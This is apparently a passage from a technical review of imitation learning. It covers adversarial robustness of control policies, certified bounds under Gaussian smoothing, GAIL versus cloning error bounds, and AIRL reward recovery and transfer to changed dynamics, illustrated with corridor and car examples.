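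( G / (√2 · R) )² ≤ Σ γᵗ · KL_t / (1−γ)²

The published version divides by 1−γ instead of (1−γ)², which makes the limit too low. Suppose γ = 0.99 and an attack gives the policy a 1% chance at each step of entering a trap, where the attacker earns 1 per step. The attacker gains about 50, but the limit is 14 under the published formula and 142 under the corrected one.

The training method multiplies the smoothness penalty at step t by γᵗ. The correction doesn't undermine this method, because it leaves the relative weights of the steps unchanged. With γ = 0.99, the weight falls to 0.37 by step 100 and 0.05 by step 300. The penalty therefore constrains the policy less later in the run, and the higher scores without an attack suggest that the policy benefits from this. But the reported attack scores are totals over the whole run, so late steps count as much as early ones. This may be why the method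 failed to protect the arm in the drawer task, although the experiments don't isolate the cause. Yamabe and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no certified guarantee.

### Training against an attacker

Another way to make a policy robust is to attack it during training. Wang and colleagues alternate between training a policy and training an attacker. The attacker perturbs the policy's observations to make it choose wrong actions, and the policy learns to choose the expert's action anyway. They prove that this can make the policy robust. In simulated control tasks, their policies withstood both sensory and physical attacks better than policies trained with other imitation methods.

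This method requires an expert who can answer questions throughout training, as in DAgger, because attacks push the agent into states that fixed recordings may not cover. GAIL's discriminator can score behaviour in those states without an expert, though unreliably.

Adversarial training also makes the policy robust mainly to attacks like those it was trained on, which may be why it did little for the window-opening arm. Fan and colleagues use their planning attacker to try to make training more demanding. They also limit how much false observations can change the policy's action and penalise risky actions when the observations are accurate. The resulting policy completed all left turns when it was not attacked, 74.5% with perturbations of up to 0.03 and 87% with perturbations up to 0.05.

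The last two figures show how hard it is to find the worst case. An attacker allowed changes of up to 0.05 can also make any change allowed at 0.03, so raising the limit should never help the car. If the same policy faced both attacks, its worst-case success rate at 0.05 is at most about 74.5%, and the attacker in the 0.05 test failed to find the most damaging perturbations.

### Certified bounds

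A certificate covers every attack within its limits, including untested ones. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) builds on a technique that adds Gaussian noise to the policy's observations. The noise partly hides the attack, because a slight shift by the attacker barely changes the distribution of the noisy observations.

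For noise with a standard deviation of σ and a shift of length ε, the total variation distance between the two distributions is:

2Φ( ε / 2σ ) − 1

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If the total return of a run always lies between 0 and 1, the attack cannot reduce the average return by more than this distance. The table gives the limit for σ = 0.05, the noise level that Li and colleagues used in a simulated Moon landing.

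| Attack size ε | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.38 |
| 0.10 | 0.68 |
| 0.20 | 0.95 |

More noise gives a stronger guarantee. With σ = 0.2, an attack of size 0.05 can cause a drop of at most 0.10, but the policy must act on much less accurate readings even without an attack.

This limit doesn't require the environment to be smooth, and it holds for any reward that keeps the total return within the range. It could therefore apply to an imitation policy whose true reward is unknown. But the certificate covers only the policy with the added noise, so the noise must still be added when the policy is used.

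The size limit also applies to all the perturbations in a run combined. If an attacker changes 17 readings by 0.05 each for 500 steps, the combined length of the perturbations is 0.05 × √8,500, or about 4.6, far beyond the range where this certificate is informative. To keep the problem tractable, Li and colleagues also assume that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. They base this on a proof, from earlier work on the same kind of noise, that an attacker can do no better than use up the whole limit at the start.

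Li and colleagues then look for training that raises the certified return. Instead of the average return X, their policies maximise:

(1/β) · log E[ exp(βX) ], with β below 0

For small β this is roughly the average plus β/2 times the variance, so a negative β makes the policy avoid outcomes that vary widely. Moderate risk aversion generally raised the certified lower bounds, particularly for larger attacks. Too much risk aversion lowered them again because the policies became overly cautious.

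### When the right action changes abruptly

Smoothing conflicts with the task when nearby states need very different actions. Suppose a car must steer 20 degrees left if an obstacle is slightly to the right of its path, and 20 degrees right if it is slightly to the left. If the policy's steering can change by at most 100 degrees per metre of the obstacle's sideways position, the switch from left to right is spread over at least 40 centimetres. In the middle of that range the car drives straight at the obstacle, even with accurate sensors.

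A policy that switches abruptly steers fully one way or the other. A sensor error of 5 centimetres can reverse its choice only if the obstacle is within 5 centimetres of the switching point, where passing on either side may be equally safe. The danger is an attacker who repeatedly reverses the choice until the car is too close to turn. Committing to one side for several steps would prevent this better than smoothing the steering.

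A stochastic policy could in principle change its probability of going left gradually without ever steering straight ahead, but only if its action distribution has two peaks. Memarian and colleagues trained policies that output a normal distribution, which has one peak, so penalising changes in their action probabilities would tend to average the left and right choices.

Walking robots face the same difficulty when a foot touches the ground and the right motor command changes suddenly. Zhao and colleagues exclude contact from their argument that good control policies are smooth, although they also report that their penalty made a hopping robot more robust. Wu and colleagues found that setting the limit L too low reduced performance when there was no noise, while setting it too high gave no protection against noise. The limits they report range from 5 for the humanoid to 50 for Hopper. They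 used true returns to choose among saved versions of each policy, but people who rely on imitation may be unable to measure those returns.

A policy can be too smooth even when the right action changes gradually. Suppose the car's offset from the centre grows by 10% per step unless the driver corrects it, and the policy moves the car back by k times the offset it observes. With a true offset x and a sensor error e, the next offset is:

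1.1x − k(x + e)

The table gives the largest offset that sensor errors of up to ε can eventually cause.

| Strength of correction k | Largest eventual offset |
|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | Unlimited |
| 0.15 | 3ε |
| 0.5 | 1.25ε |
| 1.1 | 1.1ε |
| 2.0 | 20ε |

Here k is also the policy's Lipschitz constant. Reducing it from 2.0 to 1.1 makes the car much more robust, but reducing it further makes the car less robust, because the policy no longer corrects the drift quickly enough. The policies with k = 0.15 and k = 1.1 perform identically when the readings are accurate and the car starts in the centre. A bound proportional to the Lipschitz constant is lower for k = 0.15, even though that policy strays further when its sensor is wrong.

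## Where adversarial imitation and inverse reinforcement learning generalise differently

A policy that copes with a faulty sensor can still fail when it has to go beyond its demonstrations. Papers on imitation call this ability generalisation, but they use the word for three different things:

- learning the expert's full behaviour from a few recordings;
- acting well in states that the recordings don't contain, in the same environment;
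- acting well after the dynamics or the task have changed.

GAIL and inverse reinforcement learning are similar on the first two but differ on the third, because the expert's behaviour may no longer work while the expert's reward still applies.

### From a few recordings to the full behaviour

Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, compare how much return a clone and a GAIL policy can lose. For the clone, let ε be the average KL divergence between its action probabilities and the expert's, in the states the expert visits. If no reward is larger than r_max in size, then:

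loss in return ≤ 2√2 · r_max · √ε / (1−γ)²

For GAIL, let ε be the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures. The bound then has 1−γ in place of (1−γ)². The paper gives only the rate of growth for GAIL, but a standard inequality gives the same factor of 2√2. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, two policies' returns can differ by at most 200, so a bound is informative only if it is below 200. The cloning bound meets this condition only when ε is below 0.00005, while the GAIL bound meets it for ε up to 0.5. The Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds 0.69.

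The comparison overstates GAIL's advantage because ε measures different errors for the two methods. For cloning, ε measures the error in single choices, before errors compound, whereas for GAIL it compares whole runs and so already includes the compounding. The bound also does not show how hard it is to make GAIL's ε small. Xu, Li and Yu acknowledge that their result does not make GAIL better overall, but in their tests on simulated robots with three demonstrations, cloning fell behind GAIL as γ approached 1.

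These bounds don't explain why adversarial imitation can succeed with a single demonstration. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies a variant that minimises the total variation distance between occupancy measures. The table shows how far this variant and behavioural cloning fell short of the expert's return on Hopper when trained on one demonstration. Negative numbers mean that the learner did better than the expert.

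| Steps per run | Cloning | Adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 16 |
| 500 | 571 | −6 |
| 1,000 | 2,543 | 33 |
| 2,000 | 6,241 | −32 |

A small example from the paper shows how this can happen. It has two safe states and a trap. Each run lasts two steps and starts in either safe state with equal probability. In a safe state, the expert's action earns 1 and leads to a safe state, while the only other action earns nothing and leads to the trap, where no action earns a reward. By chance, both recordings of the expert start in the first safe state. In one the expert stays there, and in the other it moves to the second.

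The clone has no information about how to act when it starts in the second state, so it chooses its first action there at random. It falls into the trap in a quarter of all runs, for an average cost of 0.5 out of 2. The adversarial learner also starts in the second state half the time, and its first step then cannot match the recordings. But in both recordings the expert is in a safe state at the second step, and only the expert's action leads to one, so the learner takes that action even though it has never seen the expert start in the second state.

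For tasks of this kind, where one wrong action leads permanently to worthless states, Xu and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most proportional to:

min( 1, √(|S|/N) )

Here |S| is the number of states and N is the number of demonstrations. The length of the run does not appear. The proof assumes finitely many states and known dynamics. In other tasks the loss grows in proportion to the length of the run. In the paper's example, every state leads only back to itself, so later steps give no guidance about earlier ones.

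### The challenge from plain cloning

Cloning can do better than these comparisons suggest. In one test, Xu and colleagues used an artificial task with 19 safe states, a trap and 1,000 steps. With one demonstration, the clone lost 999 of the 1,000 available points and the adversarial learner lost 0.7. But this clone learned a separate policy for every time step, so for each step it had an example of the expert's action in only one state. A clone with one policy for all steps would probably have had examples from all 19 safe states in the same demonstration.

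For clones that share parameters across time steps, Foster and colleagues derive linear growth from the bound:

loss in return ≤ 8G · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

G is the range of a run's total reward, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of recorded runs. The bound holds with probability at least 1−δ, provided the expert is one of the candidates. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, G equals the number of steps. Foster and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on linear growth in general, even when the dynamics are known or the expert can be queried during training, so GAIL's practice in the environment does not guarantee an advantage.

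With one demonstration, this result's bound is at least 5.5G, which is more than a policy could lose, so it does not usefully apply to the Hopper results above, where the clone's loss grew much faster than the length of the run, at least up to 1,000 steps. The result also requires a deterministic expert. For experts who act partly at random, Foster and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the run's length. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes this kind of random expert.

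### How much the discriminator should distinguish

An unconstrained discriminator can overfit to short recordings. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measure the distance between two policies as the largest difference in their average reward under any reward in a chosen class. They prove that a policy close to the recordings by this measure is also close to the expert, provided the class is not too rich. After a correction for how similar neighbouring steps are, the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of recorded steps, so four times as much data halves it.

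A small class has a cost, because two policies can look the same to it and still behave differently. In the extreme case it contains only constant functions, and then every policy looks like a perfect imitation. Chen and colleagues recognise this trade-off but do not bound the loss in the true return. Xu, Li and Yu do:

loss in return ≤ C_r / (1−γ) · (error from the policy class + error from limited data + training error)

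The coefficient C_r measures how much the functions in the class have to be scaled up and added together to produce the true reward. A richer class makes C_r smaller but increases the error from limited data.

Besides stabilising training, Lipschitz regularisation may therefore make the learner less likely to imitate chance features of the recordings, because limiting the discriminator's slope makes the discriminator class smaller. The limit helps only if it removes functions that change more sharply, relative to their range, than the true reward does. Simply halving every function would halve the errors in brackets but double C_r, leaving the bound unchanged. In Xu, Li and Yu's experiments, a gradient penalty with a weight of 0.1 or 1 gave better policies than no penalty or a weight of 10.

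### Unseen states in the same environment

In theory, GAIL learns the same policy as inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning if both use the same regulariser. Neither should therefore generalise better to unseen states as long as the environment stays the same.

The experimental results are broadly consistent. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced AIRL and compared it with GAIL on four tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task and no change between training and testing.

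| Task | GAIL | AIRL | AIRL, reward depends on state only | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −226 | −205 | −222 | −180 |
| Ant | 1,359 | 1,239 | 1,089 | 1,538 |
| Swimmer | 140 | 139 | 136 | 141 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,643 | 1,840 | 892 | 1,811 |

GAIL did better on two tasks and AIRL on the other two, but Fu and colleagues consider the differences negligible. The restricted version of AIRL, designed for changed dynamics, did much worse on HalfCheetah.

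Even in the same environment, a recovered reward can be used to train a new policy if the agent must later start from states that training never reached. GAIL's policy has learned nothing in those states, and its final discriminator is a poor reward for training a new one. But the recovered reward may also be wrong there, since the expert never visited those states.

### A corridor with swapped controls

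Suppose a corridor has five cells, numbered from left to right. The agent starts in cell 3 and has two buttons, left and right. The expert wants to be in cell 5, so it presses right twice and then keeps pressing right against the wall. Three things a learner might take from this fit the recordings perfectly:

- a policy that always presses right;
- a reward for pressing right;
- a reward for being in cell 5.

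Now someone swaps the wires, so that the right button moves the agent left. The copied policy walks to cell 1 and stays there. A new policy trained on the reward for pressing right does the same. A new policy trained on the reward for being in cell 5 learns to press left and reaches the goal.

A learned reward therefore generalises only if it describes the expert's goal rather than how the expert reached it under the old dynamics, and only if that goal stays the same. If the goal moves to cell 1, a reward for being in cell 5 fails as badly as the copied policy.

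Unlike the copied policy, the retrained policy also practises in the new corridor. Comparisons between the two approaches often mix the benefit of a good reward with the benefit of this practice.

### Why the demonstrations fit many rewards

The reward for pressing right may look like a careless choice, but standard methods can easily arrive at something similar. The cause is reward shaping, which adds a term to the reward without changing the best policy:

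new reward = r(s) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ can be any function of the state. Over a run, the reward that Φ adds when the agent enters a state is subtracted when it leaves, so Φ's contribution to the total depends only on the starting state.

Let r be 1 in cell 5 and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9, and let Φ be the best return available from each cell. This is 10 in cell 5, 9 in cell 4 and 8.1 in cell 3. In the original corridor, the shaped reward for each button is:

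| Cell | Reward for being there | Shaped reward, right | Shaped reward, left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.66 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −1.39 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −1.54 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.71 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | −0.90 |

The shaped reward has become a penalty for pressing left. In the original corridor it leads to the same behaviour as the true reward. After the swap, pressing right forever earns 0 under the shaped reward, while walking to the goal earns about −10.4, so a new learner walks away from the goal.

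The shaped reward does damage because it is stored as a function of the state and the button, so it depends on the old wiring. If it took the actual next state s′ as an input instead, the extra terms would still cancel after the swap.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that, if the expert maximises return plus an entropy bonus, even knowing the exact probability of each of its actions in every state identifies the reward only up to shaping. Shaping leaves one free number per state. The corridor's reward table has ten numbers, one for each combination of cell and button, so five of them remain undetermined, one for each cell.

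### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

The simple form of AIRL has exactly this problem. Its recovered reward f scores each action by how likely the expert is to choose it. In the corridor f is high for pressing right and low for pressing left, so it fails after the swap. Fu and colleagues therefore keep the form of the discriminator but split f into two parts:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

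The network g takes only the current state as input, so it cannot reward pressing a particular button. The network h captures the shaping. After training, the user keeps g as the recovered reward and discards h.

With ideal training, g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the expert's value function plus a constant. In the corridor, g would be higher by 1 in cell 5 than anywhere else. The proof relies on three conditions:

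- The true reward depends only on the state. If the expert also wants to save fuel, g has no way to represent the cost of an action.
- The dynamics are deterministic.
- All states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

The corridor meets the last condition only because of its walls. From cell 3, an agent can reach cell 2 or cell 4, which links those two even cells, and the moves from cell 2 link odd cells in the same way. At the wall, an agent in cell 1 can stay there or move to cell 2, which joins the two groups. On a ring of six cells where every action moves the agent one place, nothing joins them. The recovered reward could then include a bonus for every even cell, which would make no difference in training because every policy alternates between odd and even cells. But in a new environment where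 the agent could stand still, it might stop on an even cell to collect the bonus.

Fu and colleagues tested AIRL in two changed environments. In the first, an agent had to get past a wall to reach a target in a small maze. It could pass the wall only on the left during training and only on the right during testing. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the target. Rewards that also depended on the action encouraged the agent to follow the old, blocked route.

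In the second experiment, a four-legged Ant robot learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two of its legs. The table gives average scores over five runs.

| Method | What happened after the change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | Trained a new policy | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | Trained a new policy on the learned reward | 130.3 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | Trained a new policy on the learned reward | −43.4 |
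| GAIL | Used the old policy unchanged | −58.8 |

GAN-GCL is an earlier adversarial method that evaluates whole runs instead of single steps. With AIRL's reward, the robot learned to turn round and crawl with its two working legs, and reached about 41% of the score available with the true reward.

The gap between AIRL and GAIL cannot be attributed to the recovered reward alone, because AIRL's policy was trained with the damaged body and GAIL's was not. GAN-GCL's policy was also trained with the damaged body and still failed, so this training was not sufficient. But GAN-GCL is a weak comparison, since it had already performed poorly with the undamaged Ant.

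### Learning from several environments

Another way to remove the ambiguity is to watch the expert in more than one environment. In the original corridor the expert presses right, and in the swapped one it presses left. A reward for a particular button cannot explain both. If the expert's action probabilities are known exactly in both corridors, they determine the reward up to a constant added to every reward, which does not change the best policy.

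Real demonstrations only approximate the expert's policy, and this can make two environments far less informative. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) give an example with two states and two actions, where the expert earns 1 per step in one of the states. Actions have no effect on the next state in the first environment, and one action has a very small effect in the second, so the expert acts almost at random in both.

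Suppose the learner recovers the reward with its sign reversed and so penalises the state the expert likes. Almost random behaviour is nearly optimal for this reward too, so the reversed reward fits both sets of demonstrations. The two environments still satisfy the mathematical condition that guarantees recovery from perfect knowledge. In a third environment, where actions matter, a policy trained on the reversed reward loses about 4.8 in total reward, which can be at most 10.

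Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the pass-or-fail test with a measure of how different the environments are. They prove that a reward works under any dynamics, to within a chosen error, if at least two experts demonstrated under sufficiently different dynamics and are close enough to optimal for that reward. With one expert, the guarantee covers only small changes in the dynamics.

### A recent test on unseen dynamics

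*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) tested these ideas on randomly generated tasks with 20 states and five actions. Every task in a set had the same reward but different dynamics. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations and was then tested on 1,000 new dynamics. The table gives the largest loss on any of these, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 repetitions. In the "uniform" sets, all the training dynamics differed from one another to a similar degree, while in the "mixed" sets some were alike and others very different.

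| Method | Demonstrations from | Uniform | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRL, chooses the most informative dynamics | Several dynamics | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| IRL, takes each in turn | Several dynamics | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| RIME, a robust imitation method | Several dynamics | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| Cloning | One | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| IRL | One | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| GAIL | One | 26.6 | 96.1 |

The variety of the demonstrations mattered more than whether a method learned a reward or a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning from one environment did slightly worse than cloning, even though it could train a new policy for every test. RIME learns a single policy and never adapts it, yet on the uniform sets it lost much less performance than inverse reinforcement learning from one environment.

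Villin and colleagues let the reward depend on the action as well as the state, so they did not test AIRL's state-only reward. With their reward, one environment was not enough to determine the shaping. In their theory, part of the loss under new dynamics comes from aspects of the reward that none of the training dynamics reveal, and more demonstrations from the same environments cannot reduce it.

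GAIL had by far the worst result, perhaps more because of its discriminator than its policy. Villin and colleagues list only cloning and RIME as methods that use one policy everywhere, so they appear to have trained new policies on GAIL's learned reward. A discriminator that has converged gives almost no information about which action to prefer. Reusing GAIL's original policy might have given a result closer to cloning's.

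The choice of environments can greatly affect how many demonstrations are needed. In a second experiment, the expert moved through mazes with several possible goals. Choosing the most informative maze each time worked as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The method often chose mazes with no reachable goal, where the expert wandered at random, showing that it had no preference among the ordinary cells.

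These tasks were small enough to solve exactly, and the learner knew how randomly the expert acted. Villin and colleagues leave larger problems to future work.

### Retraining GAIL in the new environment

Instead of keeping GAIL's old policy, one could restart adversarial training in the new environment, with the old demonstrations as the target. The discriminator would then keep learning, which avoids the problem of a frozen one. Neither Fu and colleagues nor, apparently, Villin and colleagues tried this.

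Whether adversarial imitation can work depends on the discriminator's inputs. In the corridor example, the expert's recordings show it pressing right in cells 3, 4 and 5. With the controls swapped, a learner that walks to the goal presses left in all three cells. It shares no state-action pair with the expert, so a discriminator that compares state-action pairs rates it as the worst possible imitation. Walking away from the goal rates better, because pressing right in cell 3 matches the expert's first step.

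A discriminator that takes pairs of successive states as input, as in GAIfO, does not have this problem. The expert moved from cell 3 to 4 to 5, and a learner in the swapped corridor can make the same transitions by pressing the other button. Retraining would then recover the right behaviour without a fixed reward.

Imitating the expert works only while the agent can still follow the expert's path. In Fu and colleagues' maze, the wall blocks the demonstrated route, and a learner that imitates it as closely as possible may spend its time next to the wall. The damaged Ant cannot reproduce the leg positions of a healthy one. In both cases the agent has to do something the expert never did. A reward for reaching the target or moving forwards encourages this, but a discriminator penalises it.

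The penalty can also be useful because it protects against errors in a recovered reward. Suppose the corridor has a side room that stayed locked during training. The data don't determine the reward there, so a neural network might by chance assign the room a reward of 1.2, compared with 1 for the goal. Once the door is open, a new policy trained on this reward will settle in the side room. Retrained GAIL would not, since its discriminator would soon learn that the expert never goes there.

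During AIRL's original training, the discriminator could have corrected this mistake as soon as the policy entered the room. When a new policy trains on the frozen reward, nothing corrects it, as with the frozen discriminator in the language-model experiment. A recovered reward allows new behaviour, but that behaviour may exploit an error in the reward. Retraining the discriminator reduces this risk by keeping the learner close to what the expert did.

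### When other players change their behaviour

For one player in a game, the other players are part of the environment. If they change their strategies, the player faces new dynamics even though the rules stay the same. Bergerault and colleagues use the Nash gap to measure how harmful this can be. The gap is the most that any player could gain by changing only its own policy, and it is zero at a Nash equilibrium.

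They assume that the experts play such an equilibrium. If the experts visit every state, learners who match their state-action occupancy measure exactly also match their policies in every state, and so play the same equilibrium. This rules out the failure described earlier, in which a player profits by steering the game into states the experts never visited.

Visiting every state is not enough when the match is only approximate. In one of the paper's examples, the experts very rarely reach an important state at the end of a long chain. A player that acts wrongly only in this state has a tiny average cloning error, but its mistake can completely change the other player's best strategy.

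The paper does find a favourable case, in which each expert's strategy is the best one whatever the others do. With n players and a cloning error of ε, the Nash gap is then at most:

2nε / (1−γ)²

For two players with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 4, compared with a largest possible gap of 20. In other games the bound needs an extra term for how much a player's best strategy changes when the others make small errors. In general, even someone who knows the whole game cannot easily calculate how exploitable the learners must be. Bergerault and colleagues prove that computing the smallest Nash gap consistent with a given matching error is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

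By recovering each player's reward, inverse reinforcement learning could in principle let a player work out a new response when its opponents deviate. But it would first have to resolve the same ambiguity as in the corridor, for several rewards at once.

### Why a smooth policy does not transfer

A policy that always presses right has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so false readings of its position can't affect it, yet it fails completely in the swapped corridor. The swap reverses the correct actions but leaves the observations unchanged, so any policy that depends only on the current observation must be wrong in one of the two corridors.

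Smoothness can even make a policy more fragile under milder changes. Take again the car whose offset x from the centre grows by 10% per step, and whose policy moves it back by k times the offset. Worn tyres reduce the effect of steering to a fraction b of its normal size, so with an accurate sensor the next offset is:

1.1x − bkx

The car returns to the centre only if bk is more than 0.1. With k = 1.1, this holds until the steering has lost about 91% of its effect, whereas the smoother policy, with k = 0.15, fails once the steering has lost a third. If the steering is reversed (b = −1), the offset grows under both policies, by 25% per step with k = 0.15 and by 120% with k = 1.1.
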